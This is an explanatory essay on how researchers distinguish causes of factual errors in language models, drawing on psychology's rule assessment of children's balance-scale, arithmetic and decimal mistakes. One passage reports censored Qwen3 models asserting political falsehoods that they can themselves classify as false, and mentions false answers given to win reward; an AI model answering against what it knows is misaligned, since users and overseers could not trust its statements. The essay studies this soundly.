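# What error patterns reveal about why language models get facts wrong: stored falsehoods and unreliable recall

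## Why the same wrong answer can have different causes

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chat assistants, is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, and it can answer factual questions from what it retains, without looking anything up. A wrong answer alone does not show what caused it. The model may have stored a falsehood, it may have stored the truth but failed to produce it this time, or it may have stored nothing that settles the question and guessed.

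To tell these cases apart, researchers ask a model the same question many times and in many forms, then compare the answers. An error signature is a pattern of right and wrong answers that would be expected from one cause but not from another. The method draws heavily on psychology, where researchers infer the rule a child is following from the child's mistakes.

### How a model comes to its answer

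*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes questioning a model as giving it a fragment of text and asking which words are likely to come next. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In a step called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process until the answer is complete.

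Suppose a model completes "The capital of Tanzania is" with probability 0.6 for Dodoma, which is correct, 0.3 for Dar es Salaam, the largest city and former capital, and 0.1 for Arusha (treating each name as one token). If we sample ten answers, about four will be wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 turns them into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.35 can repeat as consistently as one with 0.99. Repetition at temperature zero therefore doesn't show that an error is firmly stored.

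Rewording a question changes the model's probabilities, because the model computes them from the whole prompt, whereas asking the same question again only draws from the same probabilities. The change can be large even when the meaning stays the same. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked the model Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland. It correctly answered "polar bear" after an ordinary prompt but answered "Arctic fox" after a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers.

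### Four causes

A stored false belief is false information in the model that leads it to give the same wrong answer, and other answers that follow from it, when asked in many different ways. Training text that repeats a common misconception is one likely source. That the model holds such a belief is a hypothesis, and it is justified only if it predicts further errors.

In noisy retrieval, a model has stored the correct fact but can't access it reliably, so whether it answers correctly depends on the sample, the wording or the cue. Greenland's polar bear seems to be an example. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the surrounding prompt. With only an instruction to be factual, 4 to 12 per cent of the answers were wrong. With three false question-and-answer pairs before the question, 11 to 24 per cent were wrong.

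Knowledge is missing when the model has stored nothing that settles the question. The model still responds, because it generates likely text either way.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) warned against grouping different mechanisms together just because they produce similar errors. They aimed to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They distinguished these errors from consistent errors learned from bad training data, and from false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward.

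That last kind comes from a fourth cause, a trained habit of giving an answer that the model's other behaviour contradicts. This can look like a stored false belief. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor political topics. On 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, the models often asserted falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly. When the researchers asked a model to classify its own replies as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

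When a model gives contradictory answers, it is hard to tell which one it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can infer a dog's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, but they can't check a model this way if it only talks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, asks about a proposition three times without pressure, treats a consistent reply as the model's belief, and records "no belief" when the replies conflict. This rule is workable, but it doesn't distinguish unreliable recall from missing knowledge. A model that gives the right answer 82 per cent of the time would give three matching replies only a little more than half the time.

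### One question, fifty answers

The following figures are invented for three hypothetical models, each asked for the capital of Tanzania ten times in each of five wordings, at a temperature above zero.

**One wrong answer throughout**

| Wording | Dodoma (correct) | Dar es Salaam |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Tanzania? | 0 | 10 |
| Tanzania's capital city is called what? | 0 | 10 |
| Name the city that is Tanzania's capital. | 0 | 10 |
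| Complete: "The capital of Tanzania is …" | 0 | 10 |
| Geography quiz: Tanzania's capital? | 0 | 10 |

**Mostly right, with scattered errors**

| Wording | Dodoma (correct) | Dar es Salaam | Arusha |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Tanzania? | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanzania's capital city is called what? | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Name the city that is Tanzania's capital. | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete: "The capital of Tanzania is …" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
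| Geography quiz: Tanzania's capital? | 9 | 0 | 1 |

**No dominant answer**

| Wording | Dodoma (correct) | Dar es Salaam | Arusha | Mwanza | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Tanzania? | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tanzania's capital city is called what? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Name the city that is Tanzania's capital. | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete: "The capital of Tanzania is …" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
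| Geography quiz: Tanzania's capital? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

"Dar es Salaam" appears in every table, in 50, 5 and 12 of 50 replies. Someone who saw one such reply and had thought the three models equally likely should be about 75 per cent confident that it came from the model that always gives it. If only one model in ten were of that kind, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the figure would drop to about 40 per cent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", which seems right.

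Fifty identical errors are what we would expect from a stored false belief, which the model could have learned from text written before the capital moved. But a model with nothing stored about Tanzania's capital could produce the same result by guessing the largest city every time. The model might also have stored the right answer but be unable to recall it with any of the five wordings, since they are similar. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a term that doesn't assume any of these causes, "self-consistent error", for a wrong answer that keeps its meaning in every sample drawn for a question.

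The mostly right model gave the correct answer 41 times, which favours noisy retrieval. Five of its nine errors came when it was asked to complete a sentence, so that wording may be a poor cue. The cluster could also be chance. If every wording carried the same 18 per cent risk of error, at least one of the five wordings would still produce five or more errors in about one in ten such experiments. Ten samples per wording are too few to show much about any one wording.

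When no answer dominates, the usual interpretation is that the model lacks the knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers across samples as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But most of the guesses are Tanzanian cities, so the model has stored something relevant, and a stronger cue might help it recall the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested 16 models and found that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers in English, while random or incorrect openings did not help.

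### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew the underlying distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of it on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate "swim". An English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge. Memory limits can also hide competence. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) gives the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing", which English grammar probably permits but almost every reader rejects.

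Samuels and colleagues point out that a person's reasoning competence can be mistaken, since someone may faithfully follow a bad rule. They call the result a competence error. Grammar has no equivalent, because two people with different internal rules just speak different dialects. Factual recall resembles reasoning in that a stored false belief produces competence errors. Noisy retrieval produces performance errors, and missing knowledge is the Mandarin case.

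Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between competence and performance without reference to human minds, so that it can apply to machines: competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely behaviour meets it. They describe several reasons a model may perform worse than its competence allows. The task may make irrelevant demands, as when a model assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" but does worse when asked which sentence is better. The model may have too little computation to work with; one experimental system preferred a wrong word after a few internal steps and the right one after more. Or one mechanism may interfere with another, as when memorised sums spoil the output of a network that has already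 learned a general method of addition.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that letting models generate intermediate reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. This is evidence against the linguist Katzir's argument, reported in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), that people recover from slips when they get more time but language models do not. The argument may still hold for grammar, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) repeats it for sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like the "What what what" example above.

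*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* proposes treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works well for grammar but is incomplete for facts. The probability a model assigns to "Dodoma" as the capital of Tanzania changes with the surrounding wording, and the proposal doesn't specify which wording to use when measuring competence.

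### The excuse that fits every failure

Once we distinguish a model's competence from its performance, a defender can excuse any error by claiming that the model had stored the fact but the prompt was poor. If the next prompt also fails, the defender can blame that one too.

Philosophers met this problem in an argument about human reasoning. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that the standards of good reasoning must coincide with a psychological theory of reasoning competence, because both rest on people's intuitions about particular cases and idealise them in the same way. On his view, every reasoning error is therefore a performance error, and no experiment could reveal a defective competence. Stich, in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), replied that Cohen had assumed that everyone shares one competence. Whether people differ is an empirical question, and if they do, Cohen's method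 yields several rival standards with no way to choose between them.

Cohen's argument cannot excuse a language model's factual errors, because the capital of Tanzania does not depend on the model's intuitions. People still excuse such errors on looser grounds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, describe two opposite mistakes. One is treating a single bad prompt as proof of a basic incapacity. The other is blaming the prompt for a deeper failure, which can lead researchers to put endless effort into improvements that never come. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a partial rule that a failure counts against a capacity unless some explanation at least as good is consistent with the model having it. Under this rule, miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is easily excused, since the model receives the word in chunks and has no direct access to its letters.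 People still have to argue, after the fact, over which explanation is better.

When researchers blame a failure on an obstacle rather than a lack of ability, they can test that explanation by predicting in advance what will happen once the obstacle is removed. Firestone recounts how researchers suspected that chimpanzees failed to learn speech only because they had the wrong vocal tract. If so, a chimpanzee should do much better with signs. The researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who signed. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract alone didn't explain the failure.

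For the model that always answers "Dar es Salaam", we can likewise write down what each explanation predicts before asking anything more. If the model holds a false belief, it should also place the national parliament in Dar es Salaam and choose that city over Dodoma when offered both. If the truth is in the model but blocked, it should answer Dodoma when the question follows a passage from an encyclopedia article on the country. If it habitually guesses the largest city, it should make the same mistake about other little-known capitals, which a false belief about Tanzania does not predict. A failed prediction then counts against the hypothesis behind it. A defender may still propose a new obstacle to explain the failure, but that obstacle has to be specific, and it leads to further predictions.

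### What the diagnosis decides

Prompting helps when the model already has the relevant knowledge. Simhi and colleagues tested 500 errors where the model had earlier shown knowledge of the right answer and 500 where it had not, adding an instruction to be factual before each prompt. The instruction corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the first group but only about 1 to 3 per cent of the second. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of prompting somewhat, because altered prompts had induced the first group of errors.

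Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in their test, yet without intermediate reasoning, models of this class could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. They conclude that making better use of stored facts might reduce such errors considerably, whereas more training data would do little. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions.

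Neither study isolates stored false beliefs. Both marked replies as right or wrong without considering which wrong answer the model gave, so a model that firmly held a falsehood would be grouped with one that held nothing. These problems need different fixes, though. Missing knowledge calls for more training, an outside source, or a model that declines to answer, whereas a false belief needs correcting, along with whatever else the model derives from it.

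Resampling takes little compute, and choosing the most common of several answers would correct the mostly right model nearly every time. It would not help the model that always answers "Dar es Salaam", and would make the error look better supported. Farquhar and colleagues say that their own detector, which compares repeated answers, does not help when a model is systematically wrong. When the error comes from a trained habit, teaching the fact again would be wasted effort, because the model already has it. The training has to change the habit, and none of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried on the censored models removed the false answers completely.

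## How psychologists infer a child's rule from its mistakes

Psychologists use rule assessment to infer which rule a person is following from the pattern of their right and wrong answers. The psychologist Robert Siegler introduced the method in 1976 and developed it in 1981. The researcher lists the rules a child might be using, picks problems on which those rules lead to different answers, and checks which rule best matches the child's answers across the whole set. Researchers have since tried the method on language models, but most of what we know about its strengths and faults comes from studies of children solving problems about a wooden balance beam.

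### The balance scale

The Swiss psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget used a balance beam, which pivots at its centre, with children in the 1950s. *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam* (Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well, 1986) describes Siegler's version, which had four evenly spaced pegs on each arm and identical metal weights that fitted over them. Two wooden blocks held the beam level. For each arrangement of weights, the child predicted whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if the blocks were removed. The blocks stayed in place throughout the test, so the child never found out which answers were right.

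The side with more torque goes down. Torque is the number of weights on a side multiplied by their distance from the pivot. Three weights on the first peg have a torque of 3 and two weights on the second peg have a torque of 4, so the side with two weights goes down.

Siegler proposed four rules. A child using Rule I compares the numbers of weights and ignores distance. A child using Rule II also compares the numbers of weights, but looks at distance when they are equal. A child using Rule III always considers both, but guesses when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. A child using Rule IV compares torques and is always right.

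Six types of problem distinguish these rules. In the table below, "3 at 1" means three weights on the first peg from the pivot, and the left side is listed first.

| Item type | Example | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
| Weight | 3 at 2, 2 at 2 | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 2 at 1, 2 at 3 | balance | right | right | right |
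| Conflict-weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | left | left | guess | left |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1, 2 at 2 | left | left | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2, 2 at 3 | left | left | guess | balance |

The conflict-distance item has three weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 2 on the right. A child using Rule I compares only the number of weights and answers "left", which is wrong. "Balance" is also wrong, but neither Rule I nor Rule II leads to it. A child who added weight and distance instead of multiplying them would get 4 on each side and answer "balance". Psychologists can therefore learn much more about a child's rule from which wrong answer the child gave than from knowing only that the child was wrong.

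Right answers need the same scrutiny, because a child can reach them with an incomplete rule. In the conflict-weight item, four weights at distance 2 on the left are set against two weights at distance 3 on the right. The torques are 8 and 6, so the left side goes down. Children using Rule I get every item of this type right because they choose the heavier side. Children who advance to Rule III also consider distance, but they guess on these items and get only about a third right. *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development* (Schmidt and Ling, 1996) describes this as U-shaped development, in which performance starts well, drops and later recovers.

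A total score would hide these differences, because children who understand the scale differently can earn the same mark. On a test with four items of each type, a child using Rule I should get 12 of the 24 right, and a child using Rule II should get 16. A child using Rule III should also get 16 on average, answering every distance item correctly but missing most of the conflict-weight ones.

### Counting the matches

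In the 1976 study, Siegler tested 120 children, from kindergarten to the end of secondary school, on 30 problems. Hardiman and colleagues report that he could match 107 of the children to one of the four rules. Rule I fitted 23 of the 30 five- and six-year-olds, and Rule III fitted 48 of the 90 older children. Only 5 of the 30 oldest, who were 16 or 17, answered as Rule IV predicts.

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes the 24-problem test in Siegler's 1981 study. Siegler counted a child as using a rule if fewer than four answers departed from it, and about 90 per cent of the children met this standard for some rule. Luck can't explain matches this close, because a child choosing at random among the three possible answers would meet the standard for Rule I only about once in 16 million tests.

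The cut-off can leave a child's rule unclear. Rules I and II disagree only on the four distance items. A child who gets two of those right, and otherwise answers as both rules predict, is two answers away from each. We can't tell whether this child uses Rule I carelessly, uses Rule II carelessly or is moving from one to the other. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) raise two further problems in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*. The method has no statistical test of whether the list of rules is right, and a researcher who starts from a fixed list may overlook a rule that isn't on it.

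Rule III was the weakest point because it makes no definite prediction on conflict problems, so Siegler couldn't count departures from it. In 1976 he assigned children to Rule III if they got fewer than 26 of the 30 problems right, got at least 10 of the 12 non-conflict problems right, and departed from relying on weight alone on more than four of the 18 conflict problems. As Hardiman and colleagues point out, children using many different procedures would meet these criteria, including those who add weight and distance. Much of what their own 22 university students did would have counted as Rule III, though none of it was guessing. The students, none of whom knew the torque rule at the start, tried rules that work only in some cases, estimated distances roughly, and sometimes compared a problem with one they had already seen.

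A test's answer choices can also hide a mistake. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked children what each arm would do, one arm at a time. Nine of the 20 four- and five-year-olds, but none of the 20 nine- and ten-year-olds, predicted something that a rigid beam can't do, most often that both arms would go down. Siegler's three answer choices are all physically possible, so a child with this misunderstanding would have had to pick one of them, and a researcher could easily have mistaken the result for Rule I or guessing.

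### Letting the answers decide how many rules there are

Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, replaced the arbitrary cut-off with a statistical model. Latent class analysis assumes that each child belongs to one of several hidden groups, or classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each item. Software estimates these probabilities from the children's answers, along with the share of children in each class. The model assigns a set of answers r₁ to rₙ the probability

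P(r₁, …, rₙ) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c)

where P(c) is the share of children in class c, and the sum runs over all the classes. The multiplication rests on an assumption that, once we know a child's class, one answer tells us nothing more about the next.

Suppose that 60 per cent of children belong to a class that answers "balance" on a distance item 95 per cent of the time, as users of Rule I would, and the other 40 per cent belong to a class that answers such items correctly 95 per cent of the time. One child answers "balance" twice and correctly once. Multiplying each class's share of children by the probability of each of the three answers gives 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.027, for the first class and 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.001, for the second. The child therefore belongs to the first class with a probability of about 97 per cent. The model includes a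 5 per cent lapse rate for that class, and the child's one correct answer is treated as a lapse.

Researchers choose the number of classes by fitting the model with one class, then two, and so on, and keeping the version that best balances fit against the number of parameters. They then check whether the answers typical of each class match a rule, though a class may not match any rule that anyone had thought of.

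Jansen and van der Maas first applied the method to 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found distinct rules, some of which were not on Siegler's list. No class had mastered the torque rule, and the rules of children in the transitional period were hard to identify. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002), their later study of participants aged 5 to 19, again found that children of different ages used different rules, some consistently and some not.

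One of the new rules was the addition rule, in which the child adds weight and distance on each side and compares the sums. In another, the "buggy rule", the child imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing one weight at each step, until the two sides have equal weights or equal distances. If the left side has 3 weights on peg 1 and the right has 2 weights on peg 2, one step makes the sides identical, and the child answers "balance". The addition rule always gives the same answer as the buggy rule, because each step lowers the weight by one and raises the distance by one, leaving the sum unchanged. A child's answers of left, right or balance therefore can't show which of the two rules the child used. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, group both as the compensation rule and report that it was among the most common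 rules from the age of 11.

Hofman and colleagues later reanalysed the answers of 779 participants from the 2002 study and found nine classes. Six matched Rule I, Rule II, Rule IV, the addition rule, a rule that favours the side with the greater distance, and an odd rule that the side with the smaller distance goes down. The other three had no clear interpretation. The model assigned children to the Rule I class with an average probability of 0.95, but to the three unclear classes with an average of only about 0.6. These three replaced the classes that Jansen and van der Maas had interpreted as Rule III or a mixture of Rule III and addition.

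So Rule III looks doubtful as a rule. Children classified under it may be guessing, switching between procedures, or using a procedure that nobody has identified, and any of these would produce the same mixed answers. The same ambiguity arose with the hypothetical model that had no dominant answer for the capital of Tanzania.

Whether a child appears to follow a clear rule also depends, at least partly, on how the test is given. Hofman and colleagues analysed a second set of answers, from an online game with a 20-second limit, immediate feedback and rewards for quick correct answers. Four classes fitted these answers best, none of them matched Rule I, Rule II or Rule IV, and children did better when the torques on the two sides differed more. Most of these children had already practised a lot, on average about 800 problems, so we can't tell whether the time limit, the feedback or the practice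 made the rules disappear.

### When a rule counts as a belief

A rule that fits a child's answers might still be only a convenient description of them. Jansen and colleagues adopt six criteria that the psychologist Hayne Reese proposed in 1989 for deciding whether a person follows a rule or merely behaves in line with one. They argue that when a rule meets these criteria, we are justified in ascribing a belief to the child.

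The first criterion for inferring that a child uses a rule is that the child's answers fit the rule's predictions, which latent class analysis can test. The second is regularity, meaning the child shows the same pattern in different parts of the test. Children who used Rule I or the compensation rule showed this regularity, but those who used Rule II sometimes switched to Rule III and back.

If children replace one rule with another, their answers should change suddenly. Jansen and van der Maas looked for this in 314 schoolchildren in 2001. They presented nine distance items in a row, with two weights on each side. The left pile stayed on the first peg while the right pile started on the second, moved out peg by peg to the sixth, and then came back. A child who is only vaguely sensitive to distance should start answering correctly when the difference gets large enough and stop at the same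 point on the way back, but a child who has just adopted a new rule should keep using it past that point.

Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, report that seven children switched back later than they had switched over, 26 switched to correct answers and stayed there, and 11 switched at the same point in both directions. In a control series, where only the greyness of the weights changed, nine children made a lasting switch and none showed either of the other patterns. So there is evidence for a sudden change, but it comes from about a tenth of the children. Most of the rest consistently answered as Rule I or Rule II predicts.

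Reese's fourth criterion is awareness, which a child could show by explaining the rule. Jansen and colleagues set this criterion aside because children often can't describe what they demonstrably do.

The fifth is that the rule should predict more than one kind of behaviour. Van der Maas and Jansen (2003), in *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task*, timed 191 people aged 6 to 22. Siegler's account correctly predicted that young adults would be slower than children on some problems, since calculating torques takes longer than counting weights. But children who used Rule II took unexpectedly long on conflict items, where Siegler's definition of the rule requires them only to compare the numbers of weights. Van der Maas and Jansen concluded that these children always notice the distances but don't always use them correctly, and redefined the rule. That is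 a sensible response to a failed prediction, but the same times can't also count as a successful test of the new definition.

Timing is valuable for another reason. It can separate procedures that lead to identical answers, such as adding and shifting weights along the beam.

The last criterion is that the rule should carry over to other tasks. Siegler found that the same four rules could describe children's answers on all three tasks he had studied. But McClelland and Jenkins note that individual children didn't progress through the rules at the same pace on every task, so a child might show Rule III on one and Rule I on another. The list of possible rules seems to carry over much more than the rule a given child is using.

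Jansen and colleagues conclude that Rule I meets all the criteria, Rule II meets most of them, and Rule III is questionable. The verdict on Rule I seems a little generous, because they had set awareness aside and said that generalization needed more research. They say that a child who uses Rule I holds a general belief about how to deal with balance problems, which the child can apply to any number of them, rather than a particular belief about three weights at distance 1 against two at distance 2. A belief about the capital of Tanzania is particular. There is no supply of new problems with the same structure to test it on, so the evidence for it has to come from its consequences and from rewordings of the question.

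Their own experiment, with 420 children aged 6 to 10, shows why it is useful to identify a child's rule. Some of the children saw a series of distance items like the one above, with or without feedback on how the beam moved. Just under half of the Rule I users moved to Rule II, and feedback made no difference. Rule II users who saw the same series didn't change, as we should expect, because Rule II already gives the right answer on distance items and so the feedback never contradicted their answers. When Rule II users got feedback on problems they answered wrongly, 58 per cent moved to Rule III.

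The change from Rule I to Rule II also lasted better than the change from Rule II to Rule III. Two weeks later, 29 of the 35 children who had made the first change were still using Rule II, but 19 of the 23 who had made the second had gone back to Rule II, and the analysis no longer found a Rule III class. A child may learn from feedback that a rule is wrong without learning what to replace it with, and in that case the child goes back to the old rule.

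### Bugs and slips

Arithmetic problems have many more possible answers than the three in Siegler's problems, so a wrong answer is far more revealing. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began to diagnose pupils' arithmetic with computer programs that searched for a faulty procedure behind the errors, which they called a bug.

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a pupil who answered 1345 to 328 + 917 instead of 1245. The pupil added 8 and 7, wrote 5 and carried 1. The next column, 2 + 1 plus the carried 1, came to 4. In the last column, the pupil added the same carried 1 again, getting 13 for 3 + 9 instead of 12. A child who counts carries on the fingers and forgets to fold them down afterwards would make this mistake.

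If this diagnosis is right, the pupil should answer 1141 to 989 + 52, by carrying 1 from the first column, keeping it when another 1 is carried from the second, and adding 2 to the final 9. The pupil should get 41 + 9 right, because there is no third column where the old carry could cause an error.

In another case, whenever a column came to ten or more, a boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. His teacher had thought for much of the school year that his errors were random, and Brown and colleagues thought so too at first. In one word problem he had to add 2975 and 1828, and he answered 3191. The units came to 13, so he wrote 1. The tens came to 9, the hundreds came to 17, so he wrote 1 again, and the thousands came to 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. The same bug appeared in his multiplication.

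Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a strict standard for such a diagnosis. A bug must predict a pupil's answers to an entire test, including which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits they will write. Errors that do not fit may be slips, which are unintended actions and therefore performance errors in the sense of the last section. Someone who slips on 328 + 917 should usually get it right on a second try, and has no reason to be wrong by exactly 100.

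By 1980 their programs had analysed the work of several thousand pupils, mostly on subtraction, and had produced a catalogue of bugs. New tests added little to it. Brown and VanLehn wanted to know why pupils have these bugs and not others. They propose that a pupil starts with an incomplete procedure because they forgot a step or never learned it. On some problem the procedure leads to an impasse, a step the pupil can't carry out, so the pupil improvises a repair and carries on.

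Borrowing from a zero is a typical impasse. To work out 305 − 147, a pupil needs to borrow for the units column, but the tens column contains 0. The pupil might treat the 5 as 15 anyway and leave the 0 alone. The units then give 15 − 7 = 8. For the tens, the pupil borrows from the 3, leaving 2, and gets 10 − 4 = 6. The hundreds give 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is 168 instead of 158. Another pupil might skip the zero and borrow from the 3 for the units, which again give 8. This pupil then borrows from the hundreds a second time for the tens, which reduces the original 3 to 1, and gets 68. The two pupils lack the same piece of knowledge but reach different wrong answers, and each answer shows which repair the pupil chose.

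The origin of these bugs may matter more than the bugs themselves for explaining why language models get facts wrong. On Brown and VanLehn's account, a pupil who always answers 168 may have a gap in their knowledge and fill it the same way each time, without having learned a false procedure. A model that always guesses a country's largest city as its capital would be doing the same.

An account of this kind could easily become too flexible, since a theorist can invent a plausible story for almost any error. Brown and VanLehn guarded against that by requiring their theory to generate the bugs pupils actually show, and none so absurd that experts agree no pupil would ever have them. They admitted that the theory fell short because the part that determines which incomplete procedures pupils start from had known faults, though the part that describes repairs seemed adequate to them.

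### Rule-like behaviour with no rule inside

The psychologist James McClelland raised the main objection to this in 1989 with a small neural network, a program of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. As McClelland and Jenkins describe it, ten input units stood for the possible numbers of weights on the two sides and ten for the possible distances. These fed four intermediate units, two for weight and two for distance, which fed two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". If one output exceeded the other by more than 0.333, McClelland took that side as the answer, and otherwise he took "balance".

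McClelland trained the network on random samples of problems with the correct answers, without building in any rule. He included extra problems with equal distances because he assumed that children see more cases in which weight decides the outcome. Schmidt and Ling report that the network went through Siegler's stages in order, and that its performance on conflict-weight items fell and then recovered, as children's does. It never settled into using Rule IV consistently.

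Children's behaviour can look as if it follows a rule even when the underlying process is a matter of degree. In a formula used by Hofman and colleagues, a child adds up the differences in weight and distance, each multiplied by its importance, and answers "balance" if the total is too small. Suppose weight counts for 0.8 and distance for 0.2, and the total must exceed 0.5 before the child picks a side. With 3 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 at distance 2 on the right, weight contributes 0.8 to the left and distance 0.2 to the right. The total favours the left by 0.6, so the child answers "left", as under Rule I. With 2 at 1 against 2 at 2, only distance differs, the total is 0.2, and the child answers "balance", also as under Rule I. But with 2 at 1 against 2 at 4, the total is 0.6 and the child correctly answers "right". A test that used only small differences in distance could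 not distinguish this child from one who really uses Rule I.

In 1986 Ferretti and Butterfield found that children more often answered correctly when the torques on the two sides were far apart, so the same child could seem to use a more advanced rule on one set of problems than on another. A child who strictly followed one rule should treat all problems of the same type alike. Jansen and van der Maas replied that the effect appears only when the difference is extreme. Schapiro and McClelland read the same data as showing accuracy rising steadily as the difference grows.

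Jansen and van der Maas found in 1997 that latent class models did not fit the answers of McClelland's network, and concluded that rules could not describe its behaviour. The network had passed Siegler's less strict test, which counts how many answers match a rule's predictions. Jansen and colleagues report mixed results for a later type of network, which adds intermediate units as it learns. Some of the classes found in its answers matched Rule I, Rule II and the addition rule, but others followed rules never seen in children.

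Schapiro and McClelland, who defend the networks, object that latent class analysis assumes the answers come from a limited number of classes, which is the point in dispute. They also show that its results can change with the constraints a researcher imposes. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen had earlier replied to other critics in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (2007). They argued that Siegler's original method amounts to a very restricted form of latent class analysis, so returning to it gains nothing. They added that the analysis reliably detected even small classes in simulations, and that networks have trouble with balance items, which are about the easiest on the test.

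Schapiro and McClelland then built a new version of the network that had some random variation in its processing and kept learning from its own answers during the test. It reproduced nearly all the patterns that Jansen and van der Maas had taken as signs of a sudden change of rule, including the delayed switch back. But a few children showed larger jumps than the network typically produced.

The analysis by Hofman and colleagues suggests that each side is partly right. When they fitted the weighted formula to the written test, 36 per cent of the participants relied on weight alone for conflict items, and most of the others gave weight and distance roughly equal importance. This grouping is hard to reconcile with the idea that children are spread smoothly along one scale. In the online game, only about 4 per cent relied on weight alone.

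None of this shows what is going on inside the child. Schmidt and Ling trained a program of the opposite kind, a decision tree, which sorts problems by applying a series of explicit tests to them. It too went through the stages in order and showed the fall and recovery on conflict-weight items. It also did better when the torques were further apart, an effect that critics had cited as evidence against explicit rules.

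## Rule assessment applied to language models

Rule assessment needs only questions and answers, so researchers can use it on a language model much as Siegler used it on children. They write down what each candidate rule predicts, then compare the predictions with the model's errors. Comparing decimals is a good first test because researchers have documented the false rules that children use, and some language models once answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

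### False rules for decimals

Many young pupils think 0.4 is smaller than 0.35 because they read the digits after the point as whole numbers. Others think the shorter decimal is larger. Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation*, trace one version of this second rule to fractions. A pupil who knows that 1/4 is greater than 1/35 correctly decides that 0.4 is greater than 0.35, but for the wrong reason. Some pupils also add an isolated fact, such as that a zero straight after the point makes a number small, to the rule they already have.

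Three pairs can tell these rules apart.

| Which is larger? | Correct answer | Whole-number rule | Whole-number rule plus the fact about zero | Shorter is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.63 or 4.8 | 4.8 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4.08 or 4.7 | 4.7 | wrong | right | right |
| 4.45 or 4.4 | 4.45 | right | right | wrong |

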